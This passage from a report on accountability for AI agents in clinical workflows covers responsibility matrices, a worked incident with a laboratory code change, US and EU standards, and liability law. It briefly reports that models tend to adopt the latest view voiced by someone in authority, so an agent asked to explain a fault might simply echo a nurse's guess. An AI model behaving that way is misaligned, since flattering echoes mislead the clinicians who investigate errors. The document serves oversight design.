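The researchers tested the agent on the records of 546 past emergency admissions to one American hospital, and it diagnosed 86.5% of them correctly. In the roughly half of cases where it was most confident, it was right 98.5% of the time, which implies about 75% for the rest. A hospital could authorise the confident diagnoses automatically and send the others to a physician. But four of the confident diagnoses were wrong, and the researchers traced each error to a single imaging report. The task was also easier than it would be on a ward, because "ordering" a test only meant looking up a result that already existed.

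No person approves the individual steps in this design, so whoever chose the 0.5 threshold in effect authorised every test the agent will order. A threshold of 0.5 is right only if the two possible mistakes are equally bad. If wrongly closing a patient's task is 99 times as bad as needlessly leaving it open, the agent should close it only when the probability that follow-up is complete is above 99%. How much worse one mistake is than the other is a clinical judgement. In the results clinic, the workflow owner should make that judgement with the safety lead's advice and be accountable for it.

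### A matrix for the results clinic

A responsibility matrix is a table that states, for each decision, who does the work, who answers for the result, whom they consult first and whom they inform. Managers often call it a RACI chart, after the initials of responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. Several people can share the work, but only one role answers for each decision. The results clinic could use this one:

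| Decision | Does the work | Answers for it | Consulted first | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent may do alone, and for which patients | Workflow owner | Workflow owner | Safety lead, data steward, nurses | Operations lead |
| Whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Safety lead, who assesses it | Executive senior to the workflow owner | Workflow owner | Whole team |
| Which data the agent uses, including after a source changes | Operations lead, who sets the access | Data steward | Safety lead, laboratory | Workflow owner |
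| Whether a new version goes live | Operations lead | Operations lead | Safety lead | Workflow owner, nurses |
| How many drafts each nurse reviews | Workflow owner | Workflow owner | Nurses, safety lead | Operations lead |
| Whether to approve a message | Nurse | Nurse | Physician, for cases outside the protocol | Nobody |
| Whether to pause the agent | Any clinician on duty | Operations lead | Nobody | Whole team |
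| Which patients an error affected | Operations lead, data steward | Safety lead | Laboratory, vendor | Workflow owner |
| What to tell those patients, and when | Physicians and nurses | Workflow owner | Safety lead | Executive |
| Whether the agent may restart | Operations lead | Safety lead | Data steward, workflow owner | Nurses |

An executive outside the five roles decides whether to accept the remaining risk, because the workflow owner wants the agent's benefits and the safety lead wrote the risk assessment.

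In the entry for pausing, a nurse can stop the agent, and the operations lead is accountable only for whether the pause works, not for whether it was necessary.

Responsibility for approving messages is more contentious. The AMA's accountability test weighs against holding a physician responsible for messages she never sees, because she has neither control over them nor knowledge of their risks. But under another AMA framework, on the physician's role, physicians remain responsible for weighing the evidence and for decisions that reflect each patient's circumstances, which a hospital could take to mean that a physician must answer for every message. The clinic can reconcile the two by having a physician write the protocol and handle cases outside it, while the nurse answers for the messages she approves within it.

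The rule of one accountable role per decision can still hold when the AMA's test shows that several people contributed to a harm, provided the decision is divided into smaller ones. "Dealing with missing results" is too broad for one person to answer for. The steward can answer for knowing which laboratories' results the agent can't access, the operations lead for having a warning appear on the screen, and the nurse for what she does when she sees it.

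### A laboratory changes a code

At midnight on a Monday, the clinic's laboratory starts sending potassium results under a new code without telling the clinic. The agent finds its work by test code, so it skips these results without reporting an error. The tasks for these results stay open on the worklist, but the nurses now work from the agent's screen of drafts and rarely check the worklist. The data steward's daily count of unknown codes runs at six in the evening.

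At 10:40 a patient phones to ask about his potassium. The nurse finds a slightly high result on the worklist with no draft beside it, then notices several more like it. At 10:45, without yet knowing the cause or needing to know it, she pauses the agent and phones the operations lead.

By 11:00 the operations lead has blocked the agent's account, held the messages waiting in the patient portal and saved the log. The workflow owner starts the substitute plan. About 180 of the day's 300 results still need attention. At three minutes each, that is nine hours of work, so she moves a second nurse to the worklist for the afternoon.

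The safety lead now has to find out which patients the error affected. The agent's log doesn't list them, because the agent never opened the results it skipped. The data steward asks the laboratory for every potassium result it has sent since midnight, and the operations lead compares these with the log. They find 14 abnormal results that the agent missed. Asking the agent what went wrong would be a mistake. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* warns that models tend to adopt the latest view they hear from someone with authority, so the agent might blame the new code simply because the nurse had suggested it.

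The safety lead sorts the 14 by urgency. One man has a potassium of 6.1 millimoles per litre, which can disturb the heart's rhythm, and he takes a blood pressure drug that can raise it further. The laboratory phones the clinic only about values of 6.5 or more, so it hasn't called about him. A physician phones him at 11:40, and he comes in that afternoon for a repeat test and a heart tracing.

The log can be used to check what else the 14 patients were sent that morning. The agent had written to three of them about other results, including the man with the potassium of 6.1. At 9:20 he received a nurse-approved message saying that his kidney function was slightly reduced but stable and that he should visit in six weeks. The nurse hadn't seen the potassium result because the agent hadn't put it on her screen.

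The workflow owner decides what to tell the patients. The physician has already told the man with the potassium of 6.1. The owner has a clinician phone the other two patients who received incomplete messages, explain that a result was missing, apologise and agree on a new plan. The remaining 11 patients had a delay of a few hours, and she has a nurse send them their results in the usual way. The safety lead keeps the list and checks off each patient's name, since an owner who answers for the clinic's reputation might be tempted to skip an awkward call.

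By 15:30 the laboratory has confirmed that the code changed but the unit did not, and the steward has added the new code to her dictionary. The operations lead reruns the stored test cases and sends a dangerous result for a fictional patient from the laboratory's system, and both checks pass. The workflow owner is short of a nurse elsewhere and wants the agent back by 17:00.

The safety lead refuses to permit the restart because the agent would skip results again the next time a code changed, even though it now recognises this one. She asks for a rule in the record system that sends any result with an unknown code to a nurse. The operations lead sets up the rule and tests it overnight with an invented code. The safety lead permits the restart on Tuesday at 10:00.

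### The same Monday with a vague matrix

Suppose the clinic's matrix had instead made "the AI team" accountable for pausing and restarting the agent, "operations and safety" for finding affected patients, and "clinical leadership" for informing them. Each entry sounds reasonable.

The nurse would have written to the AI team's inbox and gone back to her drafts, and the agent would have kept skipping results until somebody read the message. The operations lead would have found no errors in the log, so the safety lead would have had no reason to ask the laboratory for its list. The workflow owner and the safety lead both count as clinical leadership, so each might have assumed the other was phoning the man with the high potassium. After the tests passed that afternoon, whoever on the AI team was under the most pressure would have restarted the agent without the rule for unknown codes.

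In this version, nobody knowingly neglects a duty. The steward's six o'clock count might still have revealed the new code, but by then the man would have spent most of the day believing he could wait six weeks.

### How to check a matrix

A matrix can have one name in every row and still leave out a decision. The simplest way to look for omissions is to compare the matrix with the permissions on the agent's account. If the agent has permission to close tasks and no row covers closing them, the clinic has to change either the matrix or the permission. The clinic can then check whether the matrix covers events that start outside the workflow, such as a new laboratory code, a vendor's update or a nurse's resignation.

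Each accountable person also needs a named deputy. Someone who works 40 hours a week is away for the other 128, so an emergency is more likely to happen while she is away. The deputy needs the same passwords and power to decide, and the night nurse should be able to find both phone numbers. Appointing a deputy is different from delegating. An AMA article on introducing health AI advises leaders to delegate responsibilities to trusted people in their own areas. Delegating changes who does the work in the matrix, but the leader is still accountable for the result.

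To check that authority matches duty, the clinic can apply the AMA's test in reverse. For each person named in the "answers for it" column, it asks whether they have, in practice, the authority, control, knowledge and ability to prevent harm that the entry assumes. For example, the steward who answers for the data can't do what the matrix requires if she has to ask the IT department to disconnect a laboratory and the department takes two days.

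The easiest way to check whether someone has enough time is to add up their duties across all the rows. Suppose the safety lead has one day a week for this agent, or about 35 hours a month. Checking 150 closed tasks at five minutes each takes 12.5 hours. If the vendor releases an update every month and she spends two days on it, she has 6.5 hours left for the hazard log, incidents and everything else. Each duty is reasonable alone, but one serious incident would use up those remaining hours.

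Handovers need agreement from the person who receives the work. Xu and colleagues describe TrustEHRAgent, a system for querying health records that estimates its confidence and declines to answer when that confidence is low. This protects patients only if somebody takes up the unanswered questions. In the results clinic, a case that the nurse sends to a physician should stay on the nurse's list until the physician accepts it. People listed in the matrix as "consulted" also need a deadline, because an unanswered email can otherwise hold up a decision for a week.

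Finally, the team has to review the matrix after every change to the agent, the data, the staff or the workflow. According to Kallur, the AMA recommends frequent review of the evidence about a system and the authority it has. When that authority changes, accountability should change too. If the workflow owner lets the agent send routine messages without approval, the nurse no longer decides anything about them, so the owner has to take over that row. Otherwise, the nurse remains accountable for messages she never sees.

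Surprise is another good reason for a review. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* treats "automation surprise", when software does something its users didn't expect, as a sign that the human oversight doesn't fit the system's actual autonomy. The nurses in the example had assumed that the agent would flag a result it couldn't handle, so the clinic should find out what else they assume about it.

### When one person holds several roles

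A small clinic can't give each of the five roles to a different person, and some combinations are riskier than others. The practice manager can reasonably be both data steward and operations lead, since both jobs involve keeping the system running properly and neither includes approving its risks. Making the workflow owner the safety lead is riskier, because she would be deciding whether her own project is safe enough. A reviewer shouldn't check a sample of messages she approved herself, and whoever repairs the agent shouldn't be the only one to decide whether the repair worked.

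With two physicians and a manager, the clinic can have one physician own the workflow and review drafts while the other leads on safety and samples the first one's approvals. There is no executive above the owner to accept the remaining risk, so both physicians should sign off on it, and the safety lead should be accountable for the decision.

A physician working alone needs a safety lead from outside the practice. Two neighbouring clinics could each provide one for the other, for perhaps half a day a month, with written authority to suspend the other clinic's agents. Without that authority, the safety lead could only give advice. Larger networks could also provide safety leads to their members.

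If no outsider is available, the physician can give the agent less to do. A clinic with 20 abnormal results a day needs about an hour to check them at three minutes each. Letting the agent close tasks would save her a few minutes of that hour, which she can give up more easily than a large clinic could give up the equivalent. The matrix is still worth filling in, even if her name appears in every row, because it shows her which decisions nobody else will question.

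### The objection that it becomes paperwork

The clinic's table has 50 cells, and staff may never read it. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* observes that "human-in-the-loop" has become a compliance phrase in health care, and "accountable" could easily become one too. A hospital could copy another's matrix, change the names and file it, much as some NHS organisations do with safety cases. If the clinic also treated its table as a formality, the work of producing it would bring no benefit.

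People may also take the matrix too literally. A nurse who notices missing results might leave them to the data steward because the matrix assigns data to the steward. The clinic should therefore make clear that anyone may raise a problem or pause the agent, whatever the matrix assigns to other people.

The objection is a good reason to keep the matrix short. It needs a row only for decisions that two people might each leave to the other, that nobody would otherwise make, or that someone would be tempted to make alone. For emergencies, the clinic can reduce it to a card beside each screen with instructions for pausing the agent, two phone numbers and the name of the person who may permit a restart.

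A manager can easily check whether staff can use the matrix in practice by asking whichever nurse is on duty, once a month, to show how she would stop the agent and say whom she would call. If the nurse has to search for the document, the clinic needs to do more to make the procedure familiar.

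## What do standards ask for, and what have hospitals done?

American hospitals appear to have no national standard that requires a role like England's clinical safety officer, but they can follow voluntary guidance from the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI). The Joint Commission is a nonprofit that accredits health care organisations and evaluates more than 23,000 of them. CHAI has more than 3,000 members, including health systems, patient groups and technology companies.

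In September 2025 the two published general guidance. CHAI (2025) announced that detailed playbooks shaped by hospitals' comments would follow, and then a certification based on the playbooks. The playbooks came out in May 2026 and the certification a few days later.

### One leader for the whole hospital

*The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, guidance from Joint Commission and CHAI, recommends a formal structure for overseeing AI. One or more designated people with technical expertise should lead the use of AI across the organisation, and the board should receive regular updates. The team around them doesn't have to be new, and could include executives, clinicians, and specialists in compliance, IT, incident reporting and data privacy, as well as staff and patients affected by the tools.

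A hospital could follow this advice by naming a single person for all its AI tools. That person can't know whether one clinic's patients read their messages. For the five roles in a workflow, the guidance offers only partial equivalents:

| Role | Closest recommendation | What a clinic still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow owner | Clinical and operational expertise on the AI team | Who answers for each workflow |
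| Clinical safety lead | Someone focused on AI quality and safety takes part in incident reporting | Whether that person can block a launch |
| Data steward | Access controls, data use agreements and up-to-date data | Who answers for what the data mean |
| Agent operations lead | "Responsible parties" for monitoring AI tools | Who may pause and restart a tool |
| Frontline reviewer | Training for the role and the tool | How much time each review gets |

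The guidance doesn't mention AI agents, but its definition of AI tools would cover most agents, since it includes scheduling, care coordination and communication with patients.

The advice on monitoring is harder to apply to an agent. Joint Commission and CHAI recommend frequent checks for tools that inform or drive clinical decisions, and only periodic checks for tools that help with administration or documentation. A clinic could put an agent that closes tasks in the second group. But Joint Commission and CHAI also tell hospitals to consider how close a tool is to decisions about care and what could go wrong if it performs badly. A clinic that considered this would probably check the agent more often.

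Hospitals should also report AI-related safety events confidentially to an independent organisation, such as a Patient Safety Organization (a federally listed body that collects such reports). The reports don't identify the hospital, but others can still learn from its mistakes. This may encourage honesty, but the outside organisation can't ask a particular workflow owner to explain her actions, so the hospital still has to do that in its own incident review.

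### What the playbooks add

According to CHAI (2026), more than 150 people who work on health AI contributed to its eight playbooks. CHAI's *Cross-Cutting Work Groups* groups them under policy, organisational structures, resources and processes. Five cover processes: managing a tool from selection to retirement, assessing risk, managing data, dealing with vendors, and training staff.

CHAI advises community health centres to start by appointing an AI governance lead or a chief AI officer. They should then form a committee with members from several departments, set up a formal process for proposing new tools, and define how staff escalate a problem or override a tool. CHAI also recommends naming an owner for the AI policy. It provides a table of roles and responsibilities, and a sample responsibility matrix for its playbook on resources.

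The playbooks therefore go further than the 2025 guidance in naming individual posts, although the posts CHAI puts first cover the whole organisation. Christopher Lee of UCLA Health, a nurse who helped write the playbooks, does include individual workflows. In CHAI's *Governance Playbook Spotlight* (2026), he lists "process and workflow owners" among the things an organisation needs to put its principles into practice. He also describes making sure that the text explicitly named nurses among the people who should take part in governance, because he argues that otherwise nobody can assume they will have a say. This matters for the results clinic because a nurse is likely to know that some patients never open their messages, and a committee of executives may not.

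CHAI's risk-rating tool covers software that takes actions. It rates 11 factors in patient risk as low, medium or high. One factor is human review. The risk is low if a relevant expert always reviews the output before any action, medium if review is optional, and high if no one reviews it first. Another is distance from the patient. Back-office work is low risk, scheduling is medium, and direct involvement in care is high.

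Applied to three of the results agent's actions, these two factors give different ratings:

| Action | Risk from closeness to the patient | Risk from lack of review |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a message about a result | High | Low, because a nurse approves it first |
| Offers a follow-up visit | Medium | Low, because a nurse approves it first |
| Closes the task | Low as office work, high as part of care | High, because nobody reviews it separately |

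A clinic that rated the agent as a whole might record "a nurse reviews its output", choose low for review, and miss the one action that nobody reviews. Rating each action separately takes longer but avoids this. The clinic also has to understand what an open task does for patients before choosing between low and high in the last row.

Another difficulty appears in CHAI's example of a scheduling tool that lets patients choose an appointment, which a person then confirms. The person's review comes too late for a low rating if the action is the booking, but in time if the action is the confirmation. A hospital should define the action as the first step that affects the patient or removes a safeguard, since staff may not be able to undo that step.

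### A certificate for the organisation, not for its agents

The Joint Commission's certification covers governance, data management, risk and bias, monitoring, and transparency and training. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*, the programme doesn't certify individual products, and any health care organisation may apply, even without Joint Commission accreditation. However, Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* describes a programme for hospitals and health systems, so an independent clinic should check whether it is eligible.

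The Joint Commission deliberately chose not to prescribe roles in AI governance. William Walders, its chief digital and information officer, told Healthcare Dive that it had considered specifying who should take part, perhaps with something like an organisation chart. It dropped the idea after considering small hospitals, where the chief operating officer may also repair the boiler and draw blood. He questioned whether a clinic in Oklahoma that buys an ultrasound machine with AI should need seven people with different titles to assess it.

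The objection to fixed titles is sound, but a standard could still fix duties. It could require every organisation to name, for each agent, a person who can stop it and a person who answers for its effect on patients. In a small clinic, the same person could do both. NIST, the American standards agency, warns in its voluntary playbook that unclear responsibilities and chains of command make risk management less effective, so a hospital that designs its own roles still has to make them clear.

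Walders also leaves it to each organisation to decide which AI needs governance. He would exclude washing machines in a hospital laundry, for example, because they don't provide a clinical decision. That reasoning is sound for washing machines, but a manager could use it to exclude an agent that closes tasks. The 2025 guidance is safer because it covers scheduling and administrative services. IHI's *AI Governance* also recommends including non-clinical tools such as those that automate documentation and insurance claims.

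Certification can show that a hospital has set up certain processes. Organisations may have to show that they have written policies on permitted and prohibited uses of AI, according to Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026). They also need a list of the AI products they use and a way to track changes to them, Ken Grubbs of the Joint Commission told Healthcare Dive. An assessor could easily check whether the results agent is on the list, but would need a demonstration to find out whether the night nurse can stop it. The programme began only in June 2026, so it is too new for anyone to know whether certified hospitals harm fewer patients.

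A certificate could even do harm if managers treated it as proof that a particular agent is safe. The results clinic could have had a policy, a committee, a training course and an entry in the list, and still let the agent close the bleeding man's task.

### How health systems organise oversight

Health systems organize their governance bodies differently, and Mass General Brigham uses several layers. Groups of staff evaluate models and vendors in detail, and an AI steering committee reports to Digital Trust, the body in charge of all digital priorities. TechTarget reports that Digital Trust includes two-thirds of the system's senior managers, such as the heads of finance, operations and security. If a safe launch needs two more nurses, the people who can pay for them are therefore likely to take part in the discussion.

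Yale New Haven Health added an AI advisory committee, with members from the hospitals and the medical school, to its existing digital governance instead of setting up a separate structure for AI. About 15% of its digital health applications openly used AI when HealthLeaders interviewed one of its leaders, who thought the share could reach 60% a year later. A separate structure would then have to deal with many of the same applications as the existing one.

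Either arrangement can work. Through interviews and discussions, Duke University (2024) found that governance structures vary widely and can still be effective. It advises health systems to choose a structure that matches their resources. The AMA's *As they push ahead with AI, health leaders must set rules* asks leaders to decide how AI governance will fit into existing structures and who will ensure compliance. Yale's decision settles the first question but not the second, because an advisory committee can recommend a safeguard but may lack the power to impose it.

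Small organisations have less choice. CHAI says community health centres face limited IT systems, small compliance teams, staff turnover and little bargaining power with vendors. It suggests that they share services with similar organisations. For instance, two centres could share a specialist who tests new versions of an agent, but each would still need someone on site who can pause it.

### Do staff know the rules?

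CHAI says that 72% of health systems use or are piloting AI tools, but that fewer than 30% have formal governance frameworks. Both figures are weak evidence, because CHAI gives no source for them and has an interest in persuading health systems that they need its playbooks.

In a survey published in spring 2026 by Doximity, which runs a professional network for doctors, only 8% of physicians said that their organisation's process for making decisions about AI was clear and that they understood its policies, Healthcare Dive reports. Healthcare Dive doesn't give the sample size or response rate, so it is hard to tell how well the respondents represent American physicians.

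The 8% also includes only doctors who both understood the policy and found the decision process clear, so more than 8% may know whom to call about a faulty tool. The figure doesn't mean that 92% of organisations lack a process. A hospital's chief information officer could truthfully say that it has an AI committee even if most of its doctors have never heard of it.

For a blended team, the doctors' answer is more useful, because a nurse who doesn't know the process can't use it when an agent starts skipping results. A better survey would ask managers and frontline staff at the same hospital who can pause a particular agent, then compare their answers. It would also separate large hospitals from small ones, because a small clinic may have no written process even though all its staff know whom to ask.

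### What only a governance body can do

A governance body can see patterns that a single workflow team can't. Suppose three clinics use the same results agent, and each checks 50 closed tasks in a month and finds one that the agent should have left open. One error in 50 is consistent with a true error rate from under 0.1% to about 11%, at 95% confidence, so each clinic might dismiss it as a rare slip. Together the clinics have three errors in 150, which narrows the range to roughly 0.4–6%. The governance body has good reason to ask the vendor for an explanation and to check whether other clinics have the same problem.

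The governance body also has more power outside the workflow. A vendor may refuse one clinic's request for notice of updates but agree when a health system makes notice a condition of purchase. The body can also set minimum conditions for every team, such as paid time for human review. Lee warns in CHAI's interview that the time AI saves could turn into heavier workloads. A workflow owner under pressure to clear a backlog might accept that, but she couldn't if the governance body refused to approve any agent without a limit on drafts per reviewer.

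These powers matter more because outside checks are limited. IHI describes a "flipped responsibility", in which the health system, rather than the vendor or regulator, is accountable for validating AI. It recommends minimum standards for vendor relationships, internal reporting of harm and clear escalation routes. Federal oversight is limited, and Healthcare Dive reports that government officials have criticised CHAI, arguing that it would stifle start-ups with regulation.

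Most importantly, the governance body can act as the forum to which a workflow owner answers, since she can't hold herself to account. It can ask why she let the agent close tasks, reject her explanation and withdraw the agent's approval. Duke University adds that executive leadership, not the governance system, should set the health system's AI strategy. One advantage is that the people reviewing agents don't also have to defend a target for how many the hospital should adopt.

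### When the committee answers for everything

Joint Commission and CHAI say that governance "creates accountability", and it can, but a committee can also make it harder to tell who is accountable. Suppose a hospital's AI committee reviews the results agent before launch. The lawyer checks the contract, the security specialist checks the agent's access, and a physician reads a sample of its messages. Each does this well but assumes that someone else has asked what happens when the agent closes a task, so the committee unanimously approves the agent without anyone having asked.

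After the patient's bleeding is discovered, the minutes show only that "the committee approved the agent". No member had a duty to examine task closure, and the chair may have changed since the vote. This is the problem of many hands again, except that the hospital now has a document that seems to show who was accountable.

Rudzicz (2025) gives a quick test for this in *Responsible AI by Design*, a set of university lecture notes. If nobody can name the one person responsible for a consequential decision, the organisation has a governance process but no accountability. Naming someone isn't enough, but the test would have exposed the gap before launch.

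The hospital should keep the committee, because a single person might know less about security or contracts and would be easier to pressure. The committee can still discuss the agent and vote on it, as long as the minutes also record who examined each important hazard, who accepted the remaining risk for the hospital, and who has to meet each condition of approval by what date. The minutes should also record the reasons of members who disagree. The workflow owner remains accountable for how the agent runs after approval, so she can't answer every later question by citing the vote.

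Committees are also slow. If the hospital's committee meets once a month and a fault appears at a random time, the next meeting is about ten working days away on average. At 300 results a day, the agent would handle about 3,000 more before then. A committee that oversees many tools also can't examine each one closely. CommonSpirit tracks 260 AI tools. If one committee had to cover them all in two hours a month, it would have about five and a half minutes per tool per year.

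A large health system therefore has to leave most decisions to the teams that run the agents and reserve the committee's time for high-risk launches, serious incidents and disputes. If a clinician on duty pauses an agent, the committee can review the decision afterwards.

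## Who answers in law when a patient is harmed?

If the man with the bleeding bowel sues the clinic, it can show the court its responsibility matrix, which assigns the rule on closing tasks to the workflow owner and the approval of messages to the nurse. The matrix may help the judge understand who did what, but the judge doesn't have to follow it, because it is an arrangement among colleagues that the patient never agreed to.

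*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment*, a review of hospital AI, distinguishes four often-confused responsibilities: legal liability, the clinician's duty to review and act on AI output, the hospital's duty to oversee its tools, and the vendor's obligations. A responsibility matrix mostly covers the clinician's and hospital's duties. The workflow owner may therefore have to explain her rule to the governance body without owing the patient any money. The clinic may owe the patient damages even if it never drew up a matrix.

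A hospital in Shenzhen, China, has tried to settle liability through its own policy, which *Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward* describes. Developers are liable for proven design flaws, insufficient training data and known errors they fail to correct. Clinicians are liable if they skip a mandatory check or override a correct recommendation, and the hospital is responsible for deployment, training and logs. If both the AI and the clinician were wrong, the administration, the developer and independent experts review the case, and the outcome also depends on national device regulations. The policy is part of the patient consent process. It at least makes the hospital's expectations clear, but a clinician who fears liability for rejecting good advice may accept doubtful advice too readily.

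### Four kinds of claim

A patient's lawyer would usually consider four kinds of claim. The details vary between countries and between American states.

The first is *professional negligence*, or malpractice. The patient must show that a clinician gave worse care than a reasonably competent colleague would have given in similar circumstances, and that this caused the harm. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* reports that courts have been reluctant to let physicians blame a tool. Courts have held physicians liable for relying on faulty guidelines or diagnostic software, because physicians must verify critical information independently. The nurse in the results clinic could say that nothing on her screen suggested an earlier result, but the patient's lawyer would ask why she didn't look for one, which is how a clinician can become a liability sink.

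Under *vicarious liability*, an employer pays for negligence by its employees in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If the nurse was negligent, the clinic would normally pay. But many American physicians aren't employees of the hospitals where they work, so the hospital may not have to pay for their mistakes. The AI agent isn't an employee either, so if it made the error and no staff member was negligent, the clinic isn't liable under this rule.

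The patient can also claim that the *hospital itself was negligent*. The surgeons' white paper says a hospital should check that an AI system suits its patients, monitor it, install updates and withdraw it if it performs badly. This is probably the man's best claim, since the clinic let the agent close his task. He could be compensated without proving which employee should have noticed the danger, because several small omissions can add up to one failure by the clinic.

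*Product liability* is a claim against the maker. A vendor may be liable for a defective design, inadequate testing or a missing warning. The man could argue that the agent should have told the nurse it had found no earlier results. Clear instructions from the vendor to follow up unread messages would strengthen its defence and weaken the clinic's.

Whichever claim he chooses, he has to show that earlier follow-up would have made a difference to his health. The clinic may also argue that he was partly at fault for not reading the message, which in many places would reduce his damages.

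### Who bears the loss after the patient is paid

A contract between the hospital and the vendor can shift the cost of a patient's claim from one to the other. The vendor may limit its liability with disclaimers, or either side may sign an indemnity, a promise to cover the other's losses. These terms generally don't prevent the patient from suing either of them.

In a hypothetical case, a court orders the clinic to pay $1 million for harm that was mainly the agent's fault. If the vendor has promised to cover such losses in full, the clinic can recover the money. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees of $50,000, the clinic or its insurer bears the other $950,000. If the clinic has promised to indemnify the vendor, it may also have to pay a judgment the patient wins against the vendor. The executive who signs the contract should know which of these terms applies. The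 insurer should too, because a policy written for human mistakes may not clearly cover an agent's.

### What courts have decided so far

Courts have applied all four kinds of claim to ordinary medical care and equipment for decades. Formal precedent for clinical AI is scarce, according to the surgeons' white paper. The closest decisions concern guidelines and older diagnostic software, but in those cases a doctor read the guideline or the software's output and then acted. Courts don't yet appear to have settled what duty a nurse owes a patient when she approves one step and an agent takes the next by itself, or how closely a hospital must monitor an agent that acts thousands of times a week.

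Whether software counts as a "product" is also unsettled in the United States. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a companion chatbot to proceed. The case did not involve medical care, and the parties later agreed to settle it without a jury verdict.

### What the EU's AI Act asks of hospitals

The AI Act regulates how organisations make and use AI. It places duties on a *deployer*, such as a hospital that uses a high-risk AI system, and leaves the hospital to decide which employees will carry them out. The text of the main provision, European Commission's *Article 26*, covers much of the work of the five roles:

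| Duty of the hospital | Who could carry it out in the results clinic |
|---|---|
| Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Workflow owner |
| Make sure that input data are relevant and representative, as far as the hospital controls them | Data steward |
| Monitor the system, and suspend it if it may present a risk | Agent operations lead |
| Report serious incidents immediately, first to the provider and then to others, including the authorities | Clinical safety lead |
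| Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Agent operations lead |

The first duty is the most demanding. The results clinic's nurse may be competent and trained, but with 300 drafts a day and no power to keep a task open, she lacks the necessary support and authority. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* observes that teams tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. Staff rotas, training records and a test showing that the nurse can pause the agent would be better evidence for a hospital to have.

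Article 26 applies only to high-risk systems. Most AI medical devices qualify because an outside body has to assess them before sale, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*. Some low-risk devices that makers may self-certify are not covered. Annex III separately lists high-risk uses, including emergency patient triage and decisions on eligibility for public health services. In the European Commission's examples, a system that evaluates who is eligible for preventive screening is high-risk, but one that identifies people who need preventive care is not, provided nobody uses its output to prioritise or exclude them.

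Much of clinical operations probably falls outside the EU's high-risk rules. The compliance vendor Validaitor says this is usually the case for scheduling, transcription and letters that a clinician reviews and signs. The results agent is harder to classify because it judges which values are dangerous and how soon a patient should come in. Its maker may have to register it as a medical device. If so, the maker can't exempt the task-closing feature from the rules just by calling it a convenience. The EU has narrowed its definition of a "safety component", but the definition still covers features whose failure would endanger health.

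Hospitals have time to prepare for most of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, because an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The duties will apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. Most transparency duties were not postponed, so a chatbot for patients may already have to identify itself as AI.

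The rules for devices may change again before 2028. In December 2025, the Commission proposed applying the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent and relying mainly on device law. Even if Article 26 takes effect as planned, it doesn't itself entitle a patient to damages. A national court might treat a breach of it as evidence of negligence, but the Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal that would have made fault-based claims over AI easier to prove.

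### Europe's new product liability rules

The revised Product Liability Directive gives patients a more direct claim, mainly against manufacturers, who are liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault. LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025) notes that the directive explicitly covers software and AI, and that patients can also claim for psychological harm.

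Linklaters' *The Product Liability Directive* lists new rights to disclosure and new presumptions that a product was defective or caused the harm. For example, if a vendor fails to disclose evidence a court has ordered it to produce, the court presumes the product was defective. Without these rules, a patient would have great difficulty proving what went wrong inside a vendor's model. The directive also gives people more time to claim when an injury takes years to appear, which could matter after a missed cancer.

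A hospital doesn't become an agent's manufacturer just by using it, but it can take on a manufacturer's liability if it substantially modifies the agent outside the vendor's control and puts it into service. Rewriting the agent's instructions for judging which results are urgent might count as a substantial modification, so the operations lead should get the vendor's written agreement before making such a change. Editing a greeting in the agent's messages is very unlikely to count.

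Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* says the directive covers products put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026, so agents that hospitals installed earlier will generally stay under the old rules. About a third of member states had published draft laws by June, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). In a country that misses the deadline, a patient generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private vendor.

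### England

Neither the AI Act nor the new directive governs a hospital in England. CMS's *Transposition Time* points out that Northern Ireland must implement the directive, so patients in Belfast and London may have different rights against the same vendor.

A patient harmed in England would normally sue the NHS trust, which is liable for its employees' negligence and is covered by a state indemnity scheme. A nurse named in a hazard log is therefore unlikely to pay damages herself, although her employer or professional regulator can still investigate her. The DCB0160 safety standard doesn't create a separate right to compensation, but a missing safety case could help a patient argue that the trust was careless.

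A claim against the vendor is less certain because it is unclear whether England's strict product liability rules cover software supplied online. The rules come from the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which Parliament wrote with physical goods in mind. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, is reviewing them. For now, a negligence claim against the trust is probably safer.

### American state laws

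The United States has no general federal law on liability for clinical AI. Several states have instead passed narrower laws that require a human decision or a disclosure:

| Law | Who has to comply | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030, in force since January 2025 | Clinics, hospitals and physicians' offices | Clinical messages written by generative AI must say so and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed provider has reviewed them |
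| Texas SB 815 (2025) | Insurers and their agents | A qualified person must make any decision that care is unnecessary or experimental |
| Illinois HB 1806 (2025) | Mental health therapists and providers | AI may not make therapeutic decisions independently |
| Texas HB 149, in force since January 2026 | Health care providers | Patients must learn when AI is used in their care |

Pierce reports in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* that the Texas law on insurers bars AI from making such a decision even in part, and that the state can audit insurers' systems. The Texas law wouldn't affect the results clinic, because the clinic doesn't decide what insurance covers. The California law would apply to a clinic there, but the nurse's approval exempts its messages, so the patient might never learn that AI wrote the message, even if the nurse had barely read it.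 None of the four laws deals specifically with an agent that closes a follow-up task.

Utah, by contrast, announced a pilot in January 2026 with the company Doctronic, whose AI system renews certain prescriptions for chronic conditions. Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and after that the system can renew prescriptions without a physician approving each one. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers the AI. This makes it more likely that there will be money to pay an injured patient, but it doesn't settle what standard of care a court would apply to software, or whether the pharmacist or the patient's own doctor should have noticed a mistake.

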